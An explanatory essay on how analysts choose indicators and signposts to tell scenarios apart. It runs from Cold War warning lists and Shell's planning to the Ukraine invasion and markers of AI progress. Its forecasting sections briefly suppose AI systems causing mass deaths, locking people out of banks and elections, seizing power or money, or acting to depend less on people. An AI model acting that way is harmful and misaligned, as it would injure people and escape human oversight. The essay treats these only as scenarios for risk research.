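# Indicators and signposts: choosing observable markers to track which scenario unfolds

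## What are indicators and signposts, and where does the technique come from?

An indicator, or signpost, is an observable event or measurement chosen in advance because it would show that one scenario is unfolding rather than another. American intelligence agencies began keeping lists of indicators in the late 1940s for early warning of a Soviet attack. Corporate planners later developed a similar practice, and military staffs teach the technique. Researchers and governments now apply it to artificial intelligence, to track how fast AI is advancing and to decide when a rule should take effect.

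A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, written as one of a set and not as a forecast. "Marker" is a general word for anything observable that people watch to tell scenarios apart. Intelligence analysts use "indicator" for an event, condition or trend listed in advance as a sign that a hypothesis is true or a scenario is emerging. Planners tend to use "signpost" for something they monitor because it would show that a scenario is unfolding or that an assumption behind a plan is failing.

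A tenant thinks her landlord may either keep letting flats or sell the building to a developer who will empty it. She can list what she would expect to see if he planned to sell: visits from surveyors, new leases that run for six months instead of two years, and an application on the council's planning register. Each of these is an indicator of a sale. Suppose she also plans to repaint her kitchen, on the assumption that he will renew her lease in March. The renewal letter is then a signpost, because if March passes without one, that assumption is failing. An unrepaired lift is not much use as either an indicator or a signpost, since a landlord who is merely stingy would leave it broken too.

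Pherson Associates (2012), a firm that trains analysts, defines an indicator of a phenomenon X as a set of observable conditions, facts or events that would be very unlikely to occur together without X. The firm presumably specifies a set because few single events could meet so strict a standard.

### Lists of what an enemy would do first

Much of what the public knows about the technique's beginnings comes from Cynthia Grabo, who joined US Army intelligence shortly after Pearl Harbor and worked on strategic warning from 1949 until she retired three decades later. She wrote her main book as a classified textbook in the early 1970s. The shorter public edition, *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), dates the first indicator lists to about 1948. Pearl Harbor had discredited the idea that wars begin with a declaration or some other conventional notice, and long-range weapons were making surprise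 more dangerous, so intelligence agencies began listing what the Soviet Union might do before starting a war.

The first efforts were small and informal. In her 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo traces them to the Cold War threats of the late 1940s, above all the Berlin blockade. She also explains the distinction, still used in the field, between an indicator, which is an activity on the list, and an indication, which is a sign that the activity is under way. She calls an indication "a symptom or suggestion" of what may occur, never a certainty. North Korea's attack on the South in June 1950 caught the agencies largely by surprise, and within weeks an interagency group, soon named the Watch Committee, was meeting at least weekly to review the evidence. It lasted 25 years, and Grabo was a senior researcher for it throughout.

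The committee's business was strategic warning, which comes early enough for leaders to act on it. Tactical warning comes when the attack has started or when the attacker can no longer call back the forces. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) compares official definitions and finds that agencies have drawn the line between the two in different places over the years. But the writers Proctor surveyed repeatedly say that someone has to communicate the warning in time and persuasively enough that the decision-maker acts. John Bird, once the US national intelligence officer for warning, told an interviewer in 2017 that a warning that comes too late "is not warning".

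According to Grabo, analysts drew on three kinds of knowledge to compile a list of indicators. They began with logic and long historical precedent. Any country that means to attack must supply its forces, move or at least alert them, and issue the order, and most will also prepare their public. The resulting list was sound but too general for analysts to know where to look. They refined it mostly by using their knowledge of the particular adversary's military organisation and doctrine. An entry such as "mobilization of manpower" could become a dozen or more, each naming one step in that adversary's mobilisation.

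Grabo most valued evidence of how the adversary had behaved in a real crisis, preferably one that had ended in war, but this was the evidence she had least often. If a crisis had ended without war, analysts could never be sure how many of the things they had seen were preparations for an attack and how many were bluff or precaution. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 taught the agencies a good deal about how the Soviet army mobilised and supplied itself, and they revised their Warsaw Pact lists accordingly. Such lessons can become outdated. Grabo thought the Chinese intervention in Korea was invaluable to study but not an absolute guide to what China would do the next time, because its forces and procedures had changed.

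The lists changed over the years. The earliest treated the communist world as one bloc and barely distinguished possible Soviet actions from Chinese or North Korean ones. Special lists for Berlin, the Taiwan Strait and Southeast Asia multiplied in the 1950s, and the agencies then tried to replace them with single, jointly agreed lists. They wrote separate lists for the Soviet Union and China after the two countries fell out. For a time the compilers also sorted entries by how long before an attack each should appear. They gave this up because the same action could mean that an attack was months away or due that week. The Soviet army mobilised some of the units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 and 21 August 1968 and sent them to the border as early as 7 and 8 May, then held them in readiness for over three months. The army had needed only a few days to prepare to put down the Hungarian revolt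 of 1956.

Grabo acknowledged that even a great national mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the actions on a comprehensive list, and that the best collection system will observe only a fraction of those. If a hypothetical list has 200 entries, 40 of the actions take place and collectors notice ten, the analyst has 190 blanks and cannot tell from the list which 30 of those actions happened. An empty list is therefore not necessarily good news. This is also why Grabo wanted entries kept even when collectors would probably miss the action, since they might get lucky.

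Grabo thought the most useful result of an indicator list may be what analysts learn in making it. They have to work through, step by step, what the adversary would need to do before a war. Specialists who know the details of, say, Soviet logistics have to sit down with warning analysts who know in general what to look for, and each group fills gaps in the other's knowledge. She wrote that the time would probably not be wasted even if nobody ever used the finished list. In practice, collectors in the field kept the list in the safe, though they were supposed to carry it, and the headquarters analysts who were supposed to consult it often hardly needed to, because they had helped write it.

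This is one practitioner's judgement, not a measured result, and Grabo had spent most of her career on the method. Still, it is hard to accuse her of just defending her own work, because in the same pages she plays down the indicator list that her office existed to produce. In her experience, ticking off entries had never produced a warning, and she thought it never would. She called the list "a tool but not a panacea". She rated a plain chronology more highly, with every odd development recorded under the date it happened rather than the date the report arrived. This sometimes shows that seemingly unrelated events began in the same week.

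### From one feared event to competing hypotheses

The Cold War lists were, in effect, built around a single hypothesis, that the adversary was preparing to attack. *A Tradecraft Primer*, the CIA's 2009 manual of analytic techniques, presents a more general version of the method under the heading "Indicators or Signposts of Change". The agency meant the manual to help analysts counter the limits of their own minds, since they have to make sense of incomplete and ambiguous information and tend to settle on one reading of it.

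1. State a set of competing hypotheses or scenarios. For a shaky government these might be that the president survives the year, that the army removes him, or that he negotiates his way out.
2. For each one, make a separate list of the events, statements or activities one would expect to see if it were true.
3. Go back to the lists at regular intervals and note what has changed.
4. Judge which hypothesis is gaining, from how many of its indicators have moved.

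The second step is the most useful because it requires the analyst to state what each rival hypothesis predicts, and so to notice where the predictions are the same. The fourth step is weak because counting the indicators that have changed gives a rumour in the capital the same weight as the movement of a tank brigade. Grabo's remark about ticking off entries applies fully to this step.

The manual's worked example is a matrix for tracking political instability in an unnamed country. The rows are possible signs of trouble, the columns are successive periods, and the analyst grades each sign in each period by how much concern it raises. A row shows whether one problem is getting worse, and a column shows whether several are getting worse at once, which is usually more alarming. The format suited work the agency already did. *Estimating State Instability* (2012), an article in the CIA's journal,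 lists the agency's indicators among the structured qualitative approaches to judging whether a state is unstable, and adds that explicitly predictive frameworks of this kind are rare.

The CIA also claims that an agreed list of indicators takes the personal element out of a dispute. Two analysts who have argued for months about whether the president will fall can check whether the things they both named have happened, instead of arguing about each other's judgement. This seems right, but it works only if both accept the list before the evidence arrives, and some of the argument will shift to what belongs on the list. Arguing about what would count as evidence is still an improvement, and it leaves a written record that a third person can check.

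Military staffs have adopted related methods for red teaming, the practice of deliberately challenging their own side's plans and beliefs. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), a team reviewing a plan rates each assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported. Caveated assumptions call for further exploration or for monitoring, which is what signposts are for. The handbook also has a matrix with hypotheses across the top and items of information down the side, including things that should have appeared by now but have not. The matrix sorts evidence the team already has, whereas an indicator list sets out what to look for before the evidence comes in. The US Army's red-teaming school at Fort Leavenworth taught indicators and signposts in much the same form as the CIA, as one tool among many.

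### Shell's scenarios

Business planners started with several scenarios and only then looked for markers to watch. The best-known case is the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, where the French planner Pierre Wack led the scenario work of the early 1970s. He described it in two articles for the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. The industry had got used to steady growth in demand and cheap oil. In 1972 Wack's team showed Shell's managers one family of scenarios in which a supply disruption drove the price up sharply, and another in which the existing trend continued.

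Wack used the second family of scenarios to show what would have to be true for the trend to continue, which he called three miracles. Companies would have to find enough new oil in every region at once. Exporting countries would have to keep pumping as much as consumers wanted, even if they had no use for the extra money. And because there would be no spare capacity, there could be no wars, accidents or other disruptions. Managers who believed in business as usual now knew what they were relying on and what to watch for. If a producing government capped its output to save oil for later, that would count against the future they were planning for. In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, Arab producers cut supplies, and by January the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. The claim that Shell was better prepared than its rivals rests largely on accounts by people who worked there,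 and it is difficult to say how much of its later success the scenarios explain.

Peter Schwartz, who took over from Wack in the early 1980s, set out the practice as an eight-step method in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). The planner starts from a decision, identifies the forces that bear on it, and ranks them by importance and uncertainty. The planner then builds a few scenarios around the forces that are both important and uncertain, and tests the decision against each scenario. The last step is to choose leading indicators and signposts. It has to come late because nobody can say what would distinguish two futures before working out how they differ.

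In one of Schwartz's examples, Shell was considering a very expensive gas platform off Norway. Its profitability depended partly on whether Western Europe would keep limiting its purchases of Soviet gas. Schwartz's team wrote one scenario in which the Soviet Union carried on much as before and another in which it opened up and reformed. They told the directors to watch for the rise of a little-known official named Mikhail Gorbachev. They thought his promotion would be a symptom of pressures already pushing the country towards reform, rather than the sole cause of reform, which is very nearly Grabo's definition of an indication.

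### Two purposes

The two traditions use similar methods for very different purposes. A warning analyst watches for one feared event. Her list can include a hundred signs of attack and none of peace, because a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm, at least until false alarms become so frequent that people stop listening. A scenario planner watches to learn which of several futures is unfolding, so evidence that the worst case is receding is as useful to him as evidence that it is approaching. A sign common to all his scenarios doesn't help him, however dramatic it looks. He is also looking years ahead, where figures are less reliable, so more of his markers are qualitative.

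Warning analysts also face an opponent who knows roughly what they are looking for and may hide or fake it. Planners who track oil markets seldom have this problem, though oil ministers might try to mislead them. Planners can also use signposts to monitor their own plans rather than the world at large, by asking which of a plan's assumptions could fail and what the first sign of failure would be. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed this idea into a separate planning method.

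## How do you choose markers that tell scenarios apart, and do they give warning?

Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides, lists five qualities of a good marker. It should be observable, meaning that somebody can collect it, and valid, meaning that it bears on the thing it stands for. It should be reliable, so that two people with the same evidence would record the same answer, and stable enough for an analyst to compare readings from year to year. It should also be unique to one scenario.

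Vague markers are often unreliable. If a list includes "nervous" behaviour, each observer will apply a different standard, so the firm tells analysts to define such words concretely. It is harder to find markers that are unique to one scenario. For example, the firm lists a fall in emergency calls about gangs as a sign that one gang has come to dominate an area, but calls would also fall if the gangs had broken up. The fall is useful only alongside other signs on the list, such as shopkeepers all reporting that they pay protection money to the same gang.

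Pherson Associates teaches a method called the Indicators Validator for checking whether a marker is unique to one scenario. The analyst lists mutually exclusive scenarios across the top of a matrix and candidate markers down the side. In each cell she rates how likely the marker would be to appear if that scenario were true, on a five-point scale from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". She then moves the most diagnostic markers, those much more likely under one scenario than under the others, to the top and drops those with few "unlikely" ratings. The firm's sample matrix compares four forms that an attack by the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba might take, including an assault on the Taj Hotel with small arms and grenades. A report that the group was raising money would presumably fit all four, so the analyst would drop it.

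### What a marker is worth

The ratings are rough stand-ins for probabilities, and with actual numbers the same check becomes arithmetic. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a marker if one scenario is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

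Suppose an analyst expects AI progress over the next few years to be either rapid or gradual, and gives rapid progress a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. (The numbers here are invented.) One of her markers is that AI companies raise their spending on computing by half within a year. She gives this an 80% chance if progress is rapid and a 40% chance if it is gradual, a ratio of 2, so seeing it would double her odds to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. Another marker is that a leading company dismisses most of its human researchers and then makes discoveries faster than before. She gives this a 40% chance if progress is rapid and a 2% chance if it is gradual, a ratio of 20, so seeing it would raise her probability of rapid progress from 10% to 69%.

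If a marker fails to appear, she uses the probabilities of not seeing it. A year without a spending surge has a 20% chance under rapid progress and a 60% chance under gradual progress, a ratio of one third, so her 10% falls to about 3.6%. The absence of a surge is therefore fairly useful evidence, although a surge itself would be weak evidence. If there are no mass dismissals, her 10% falls only to about 6.4%, because she hardly expected any.

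The Validator handles such markers badly. The spending surge would rate "likely" in one column and "could appear" in the other, and with no "unlikely" rating it would be among the first markers discarded. The firm partly makes up for this by instructing analysts to ask whether a marker is necessary to a scenario, since the absence of a necessary marker rules the scenario out. But an analyst who uses the matrix mainly to find unique signs will end up listing startling events that seldom happen, and will learn little from a year when none of them occurs. A marker's absence is also informative only if somebody would have noticed the marker, which was the problem with the blanks on Grabo's lists.

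The analyst can multiply the ratios of several markers only if, within each scenario, seeing one makes the others no more likely. Two independent markers with a ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of 16, which raises a probability of 10% to 64%. If the second repeats the first, as when two newspapers carry the same leak, the combined ratio is still 4 and the probability rises only to 31%. Rising chip sales, a rush to build data centres and a jump in electricity demand may all come from one investment boom, so the analyst may learn no more from all three than from one.

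### Asking forecasters what would change their minds

Nobody knows the true probabilities for questions like these, so analysts have to rely on judgement. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a systematic way of collecting it for the Forecasting Research Institute. They wanted to forecast whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a world population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, named events that would change it, and estimated the new probability if each event happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own probability of extinction,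 spending about a minute on each of the 75 questions and much longer on a short list.

The researchers scored each question by its value of information, which is how much an answer would change a forecast, weighted by the chance of that answer. An event that would transform a forecast but almost certainly won't happen therefore gets a low score. The score is the share of the uncertainty about the final question that knowing the answer would remove on average. The invented spending marker would score about 9% and the dismissals about 20%.

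No real question did nearly as well with the superforecasters. The best, at 6.3%, was whether by 2050 AI systems would cause more than a million deaths that no human intended, and the world would then respond so poorly that experts saw no noticeable fall in the risk of a repeat. Next, at 3.6%, was whether by 2030 AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet, housing or jobs. These scores are low, but the most popular questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold did worse. None of the ten popular questions in the comparison reached 0.3%, and nine of the 13 interview questions beat them all. Among questions with deadlines up to 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. Most people on such sites probably choose questions they find interesting in themselves.

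The scores depend on very few people. One superforecaster gave the lock-out from banks and elections a 0.5% chance, but expected it to raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer alone scores 25%. Three of the other seven would not have changed their forecasts, and without the extreme answer the average drops to about 0.5%. The experts put the risk of extinction at about 17%, against the superforecasters' 0.25%, and ranked the questions differently, but only four to six of them answered each one. A question the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of their preliminary rankings came second among the experts' questions for 2030. The experts may have seen something in it that the others missed, or the ranking may have been chance.

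A follow-up survey shows how much double counting could matter. Seven of the superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction under all 16 combinations of four high-scoring events. If all four happened, the group's estimate would rise to 10.7 times its current level, whereas multiplying each event's average increase gives a factor of more than a thousand. Part of the gap comes from the averaging, since one extreme answer can dominate an average. Part is probably overlap between the events, because someone who has seen AI kill a million people will be less surprised to see it seize power or money.

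An event can also change the danger it reveals. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if the lock-out happened than if it did not. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary asked why such a warning shot (a smaller AI incident that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act) would not frighten governments into reducing the risk. The researchers replied that the experts did expect the risk to fall in a related study, which included many of the same experts and described incidents that killed large numbers of people or did great damage. So people may disagree about whether a marker should raise or lower their estimate of the risk, depending on how they expect the world to respond. The earliest deadlines fall in 2030, and until events start to happen, nobody can check whether forecasters will change their minds as much as they predicted.

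### Warnings that did no good

Military warning has a much longer record, and in its best-known failures the markers were visible beforehand. The classic study is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages before the attack of December 1941, and Wohlstetter found no shortage of signals, her word for clues to what was coming. They were hard to pick out from the noise, the far larger mass of clues that were irrelevant or supported some other reading. The signals are easy to pick out afterwards because everyone knows what happened.

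On 3 December 1941, Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, learned that Japanese diplomatic posts were destroying their codes. This was excellent evidence that war was near, but it was nearly worthless for telling an attack on Hawaii from one on Southeast Asia, since Japan would have destroyed its codes in either case. Washington's war warning of 27 November had listed possible targets in Southeast Asia but not Hawaii. A marker can have a very high likelihood ratio for one pair of scenarios, such as war and peace, and a ratio of about 1 for another, such as the two targets Kimmel needed to tell apart.

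The warning in Korea in 1950 was reasonably good. On 3 October Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would enter the war if American and UN forces crossed the 38th parallel, the old border between North and South. When President Truman met General MacArthur on Wake Island on 15 October, both believed China would probably stay out. Chinese troops appeared in Korea around 26 October, and American forces took prisoners and identified their units. By 15 November the interagency committee in Washington had reached a judgement that Grabo considers a substantial warning, though she concedes it could have been clearer and more forceful. But nobody halted the advance towards the Chinese border or prepared defences, and China launched its main offensive on 26 November.

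Grabo counts Korea as a failure because she thinks the purpose of warning is to prompt action. She recalls a meeting where someone pointed out that analysts using indicators had forecast both the North Korean attack and the Chinese intervention. A newcomer replied that the analysts could not have done a very good job "because no one believed you".

Warning of the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia failed in other ways. The Soviet army waited at the border for three months, which made the date of the invasion hard to predict. The agencies had plenty of reliable information, but Grabo reports that several highly relevant pieces apparently never reached senior intelligence officials, let alone policymakers. This was partly because there was too much to pass on, though she thinks errors of judgement mattered more. She also observes that signs sometimes thin out in the last week or two before an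 attack, so a daily bulletin that prints only new developments can make the danger seem to be passing.

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in "Analysis, War, and Decision" (1978) that such failures will recur whatever the agencies do. In the best-known cases, the leaders who received the intelligence made the worst mistakes more often than the people who collected or analysed it. The evidence is usually ambiguous, leaders fit it to what they already believe, and every remedy has a drawback. An agency that warns more readily will raise more false alarms, and colleagues may learn to ignore a devil's advocate appointed to argue against the prevailing view.

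Even a good marker produces false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1% and the marker has a likelihood ratio of 20. When the marker appears, the probability of an attack rises only to 17%, so about five alarms in six will be false. People remember these false alarms. In the spring of 1973 Israel raised its readiness, at considerable expense, on signs of an Egyptian attack that did not come. Egyptian troops massed again in October under cover of an exercise, and Israel's leaders put off full mobilisation until the morning of the attack. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013) lists the fear of crying wolf among the barriers to warning inside agencies, along with pressure for consensus and reluctance to annoy superiors.

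Opponents can also learn the list of markers and adapt, as Pherson Associates warns. An attacker who hides his preparations makes a marker less likely to appear before a real attack, and one who keeps staging exercises makes it more likely to appear when no attack is coming. Either tactic pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. Markers that are hard to fake or hide should stay useful longest.

### Ukraine, 2022

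The strongest recent case for indicators is the American and British warning before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. US officials quoted in Dawn said the military had noticed by October 2021 that Russian formations near the border did not match the routine drills Moscow claimed to be holding. The intelligence services then sought more information.

Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, describe what they and others saw. Important units from a large Russian exercise that autumn stayed in Belarus, along with big stocks of ammunition, instead of going home. Satellite images showed the arrival of the support units needed to sustain an invasion. Medical supplies followed, including blood. In a Reuters report carried by VOA, current and former officials called concrete signs like the blood critical to judging whether Russia would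 be prepared to invade. Stored blood lasts only weeks and an army on exercise needs little of it, so the blood was a far more diagnostic marker than the number of tanks.

But these markers showed readiness better than intention. A leader who wanted to frighten Ukraine into concessions would also have massed troops, and might have sent blood to make the threat convincing. The Intercept (2022) reported that the build-up was much easier to monitor than Putin's intentions. The Americans had secret sources on his intentions. Officials cited by Gustafson and colleagues said the Americans had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and obtained its plans in "extraordinary detail". Former officials told The Intercept that intercepted messages had probably helped, since more people had to know the plan as the orders went out.

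French and German intelligence offer a rough comparison because they watched the same build-up and reached different conclusions. The French understood what Russia was assembling, but reasoned that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion began. In terms of Bayes' rule, the French started with low odds of an invasion, and the troop movements did not raise those odds enough because they fitted a bluff nearly as well.

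This suggests that the secret sources did more than the indicators to convince Washington and London that Putin meant to invade. But access to secrets does not fully explain why European services were less convinced. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that they still doubted the plan after the Americans had shown allies maps and details of it in November 2021. The indicators deserve most credit for the first alert and for discrediting the claim that the buildup was an exercise.

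The warning was imprecise about timing. American officials thought 20 January a likely date, and President Biden told allies that the attack could come on 16 February. Taipei Times (2026), drawing on more than 100 interviews, reports that the CIA and MI6 also wrongly assumed Russia would take over Ukraine quickly. Washington publicised what it saw (NDU Press, 2023), but Putin invaded anyway. Still, governments used the months of notice to agree on sanctions and help Ukraine prepare. By Grabo's standard, the warning succeeded because governments acted on it.

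### Tests of the technique

Famous cases can't show whether indicators improve warning, because historians seldom write about the years when an analyst checked a list and nothing happened. Artner, Girven and Bruce took a more systematic approach in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a pilot review that RAND published in 2016. They read 63 documents from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. Eighteen visibly used a structured technique, analysts' term for a step-by-step method such as scenarios or indicators. Only three used indicators, and two of those put them in an appendix.

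The documents with structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes than the rest. But some of the scenario papers described their indicators so generally that they would have been hard to detect or measure. Artner and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to represent the agencies' work, and that analysts may use a technique without mentioning it. They did not check whether the documents' judgements were accurate. They concluded from interviews in 2014 that none of the agencies routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis, although the agencies had been promoting them for years.

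The few experiments found so far have given mixed results. In a study published in 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one trial and had little effect in another. A 2004 experiment tested analysis of competing hypotheses, in which the analyst checks each piece of evidence against every hypothesis and looks for the one with the least evidence against it. The method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among people with no professional background in intelligence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Defenders of scenarios reply that intelligence agencies do not use them to predict.

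*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), by David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami, compared analysts trained in analysis of competing hypotheses with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. The researchers reduced the average error by 61% with simple statistics. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then combined the answers of several analysts.

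These experiments are relevant to the Validator, a similar matrix that depends on the same kind of unaided judgement in every cell, though none of them tested an indicator list by itself. An agency would probably improve its ratings more by having several analysts fill in the matrix separately and averaging their answers than by training one analyst to fill it in more carefully.

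## How have the markers proposed for AI progress held up?

Most of the markers proposed for AI concern how close we are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly all the mental work people do at least as well as they can. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, predicts that no marker will ever convince everyone that AGI is close.

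### The fire alarm

Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. When three students sat together, five of eight groups neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference reacted only 10% of the time.

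Yudkowsky thinks each student tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried, and saw only calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, yet people leave the building when they hear one because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He also thinks people who plan to start working on AI safety once general AI is near are waiting for such an alarm.

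Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts there will be a clear, widely accepted sign that general AI is close, partly because even people about to make a breakthrough often don't see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Researchers also tend to judge how far off general AI is by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard because the easy problems have already been solved.

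Yudkowsky once asked a panel of eminent AI researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to work out what a word like "it" refers to. The best systems then scored 50% to 60%. Soon afterwards a paper reported 70%, which was much closer to the forecast's threshold but still below it.

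The Wright and Fermi stories are striking because the men were so wrong, but Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "fifty years" when the breakthrough really was fifty years away. The stories show that an expert's "decades away" is poor evidence, since experts say it whether the breakthrough is near or far, but they don't show that every other sign is equally poor. Yudkowsky concludes that there may well be warning signs but people will always be able to argue about them, which is a narrower claim than his title suggests.

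Katja Grace (2021), who surveys AI researchers at the research group AI Impacts, replied that fire alarms don't work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the experiment that she describes, with an alarm ringing as well as smoke, the person alone jumped up to investigate, while the people surrounded by actors stayed in their seats. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently wanted to finish their meals. Much of her evidence is anecdotal, including a month of tweets by people ignoring alarms, but it shows that people in a group can still be too embarrassed to react when an alarm sounds.

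Grace thinks people usually respond to danger as evidence builds up, discussion spreads and a few people risk looking silly. Fear of embarrassment slows this response but doesn't stop it. She thinks people should correct for their bias towards nonchalance, and that they don't have to choose between acting before they are convinced and waiting for an alarm that never comes.

Opinion has since moved without any single alarming event. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in a report for RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that forecasts of general AI from expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved to earlier dates over five years. This fits Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's expectation that people would stay about as uncertain as they were until very near the end. But he was right that the signs would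 remain arguable, since people were still debating in January 2026 whether general AI had already arrived.

### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, was much more hopeful about markers. In a 2020 MIT Technology Review article, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization", he proposed four markers, which he called "canaries", that would give early warning of human-level AI.

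The first was the automatic formulation of learning problems. A teenager learning to drive, for example, decides what to practise, notices that the car is at the wrong angle, and applies the instructor's advice about mirrors. Etzioni wrote that machines could not remotely do this. By late 2026, AI agents do a good deal of it in research tasks, choosing what to try and correcting themselves when it fails, though people still usually set the task. This marker has been partly met, but not clearly in full.

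Etzioni's second marker was self-driving cars, and he counted only "human-level driving". By 2025 the American company Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several cities, but only within areas it had chosen. Etzioni did not say whether human-level driving means a car must be able to drive anywhere a person can.

His third canary was an AI doctor that could interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues, with nearly the range of a human doctor. In a trial published in *Nature* in 2025, Google's research system AMIE interviewed actors playing patients by text chat, and specialists rated it above primary care doctors on most measures. The trial covered only the interview and diagnosis parts of a doctor's job, and a marker that combines so many abilities can stay partly met for years.

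The fourth canary was a limited version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Etzioni had told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do, but Alexa could not answer. He said a substantive dialogue with Alexa on a rich topic would count as a canary. Leading chatbots have managed such conversations since about 2023, so by any fair reading this marker has been met, though by products other than Alexa.

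Etzioni expected "ample time" after a canary collapsed to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a line-by-line reply, objected that an AI that met these markers would already be close to human level, and that preparation might take many years. If general AI is still to come, the fourth canary will have collapsed more than three years before it. A more sympathetic post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, suggests that engineers will have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before they can put driverless cars and AI doctors into wide use, though it is unclear whether their solutions would work for general AI.

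### The AI effect

The AI effect is the habit of denying that a task needed intelligence as soon as a machine does it. For example, once a machine can hold a conversation, people may say that conversation never needed much intelligence. Enthusiasts complain that sceptics are moving the goalposts, and sometimes they are, but Yudkowsky notes that the sceptics often have a point. Nobody knows beforehand how much thought a task requires or how easily a machine can do it by a shortcut, so the first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be ones that need less intelligence than people had thought.

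Chess is his main example. Some people had expected that a machine would need progress towards general intelligence to beat the world champion. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with techniques of little use for anything else, so observers learned mostly about chess. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, which beat leading Go players in 2016 and 2017, more seriously because it relied on fairly general learning methods. Etzioni disagreed, crediting the human team that had framed the problem and noting that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, had not substantially broadened its scope since 2017.

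Both men gave reasons that somebody else could check, which is the main difference between dropping a bad marker and protecting a belief. If a machine passes a test by a narrow trick, the test had a lower likelihood ratio than people thought, and they should disregard failures on it as well as passes. Anyone who decided in 1997 that chess skill is no evidence about general AI must also give up any reassurance they took from machines that played chess badly. Someone who named conversation as a canary in 2020 and now wants to discount it would have to explain why the models that can converse can also write software and prove theorems.

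Vague markers make it easy to hold on to a belief. In a January 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes a dispute over whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was already AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". Cotra thought the model fell short because, for example, it could not run a vending machine at a profit, but she did not find the argument very interesting and wanted clearer milestones.

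Cotra's proposed marker is a self-sufficient AI population. If every human died, the AI systems and their robots could maintain the power stations, make new chips and keep copying themselves indefinitely. She thinks AI could reach this point within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Many people who say general AI is already here would find that timeline absurd, which she sees as an advantage of the marker because it exposes the disagreement.

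It comes very late as a warning, though. Cotra says that nobody should wait for it before trying to keep AI under control, and she expects a period when it will be unclear whether the last few human workers are replaceable. It is more useful for suggesting earlier markers, such as an AI system taking steps to depend less on people.

### Questions with fixed criteria

The forecasting site Metaculus has tried hardest to fix the goalposts. Since January 2020 it has asked *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* A single, unified system must do four things:

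- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, an old chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schema test
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

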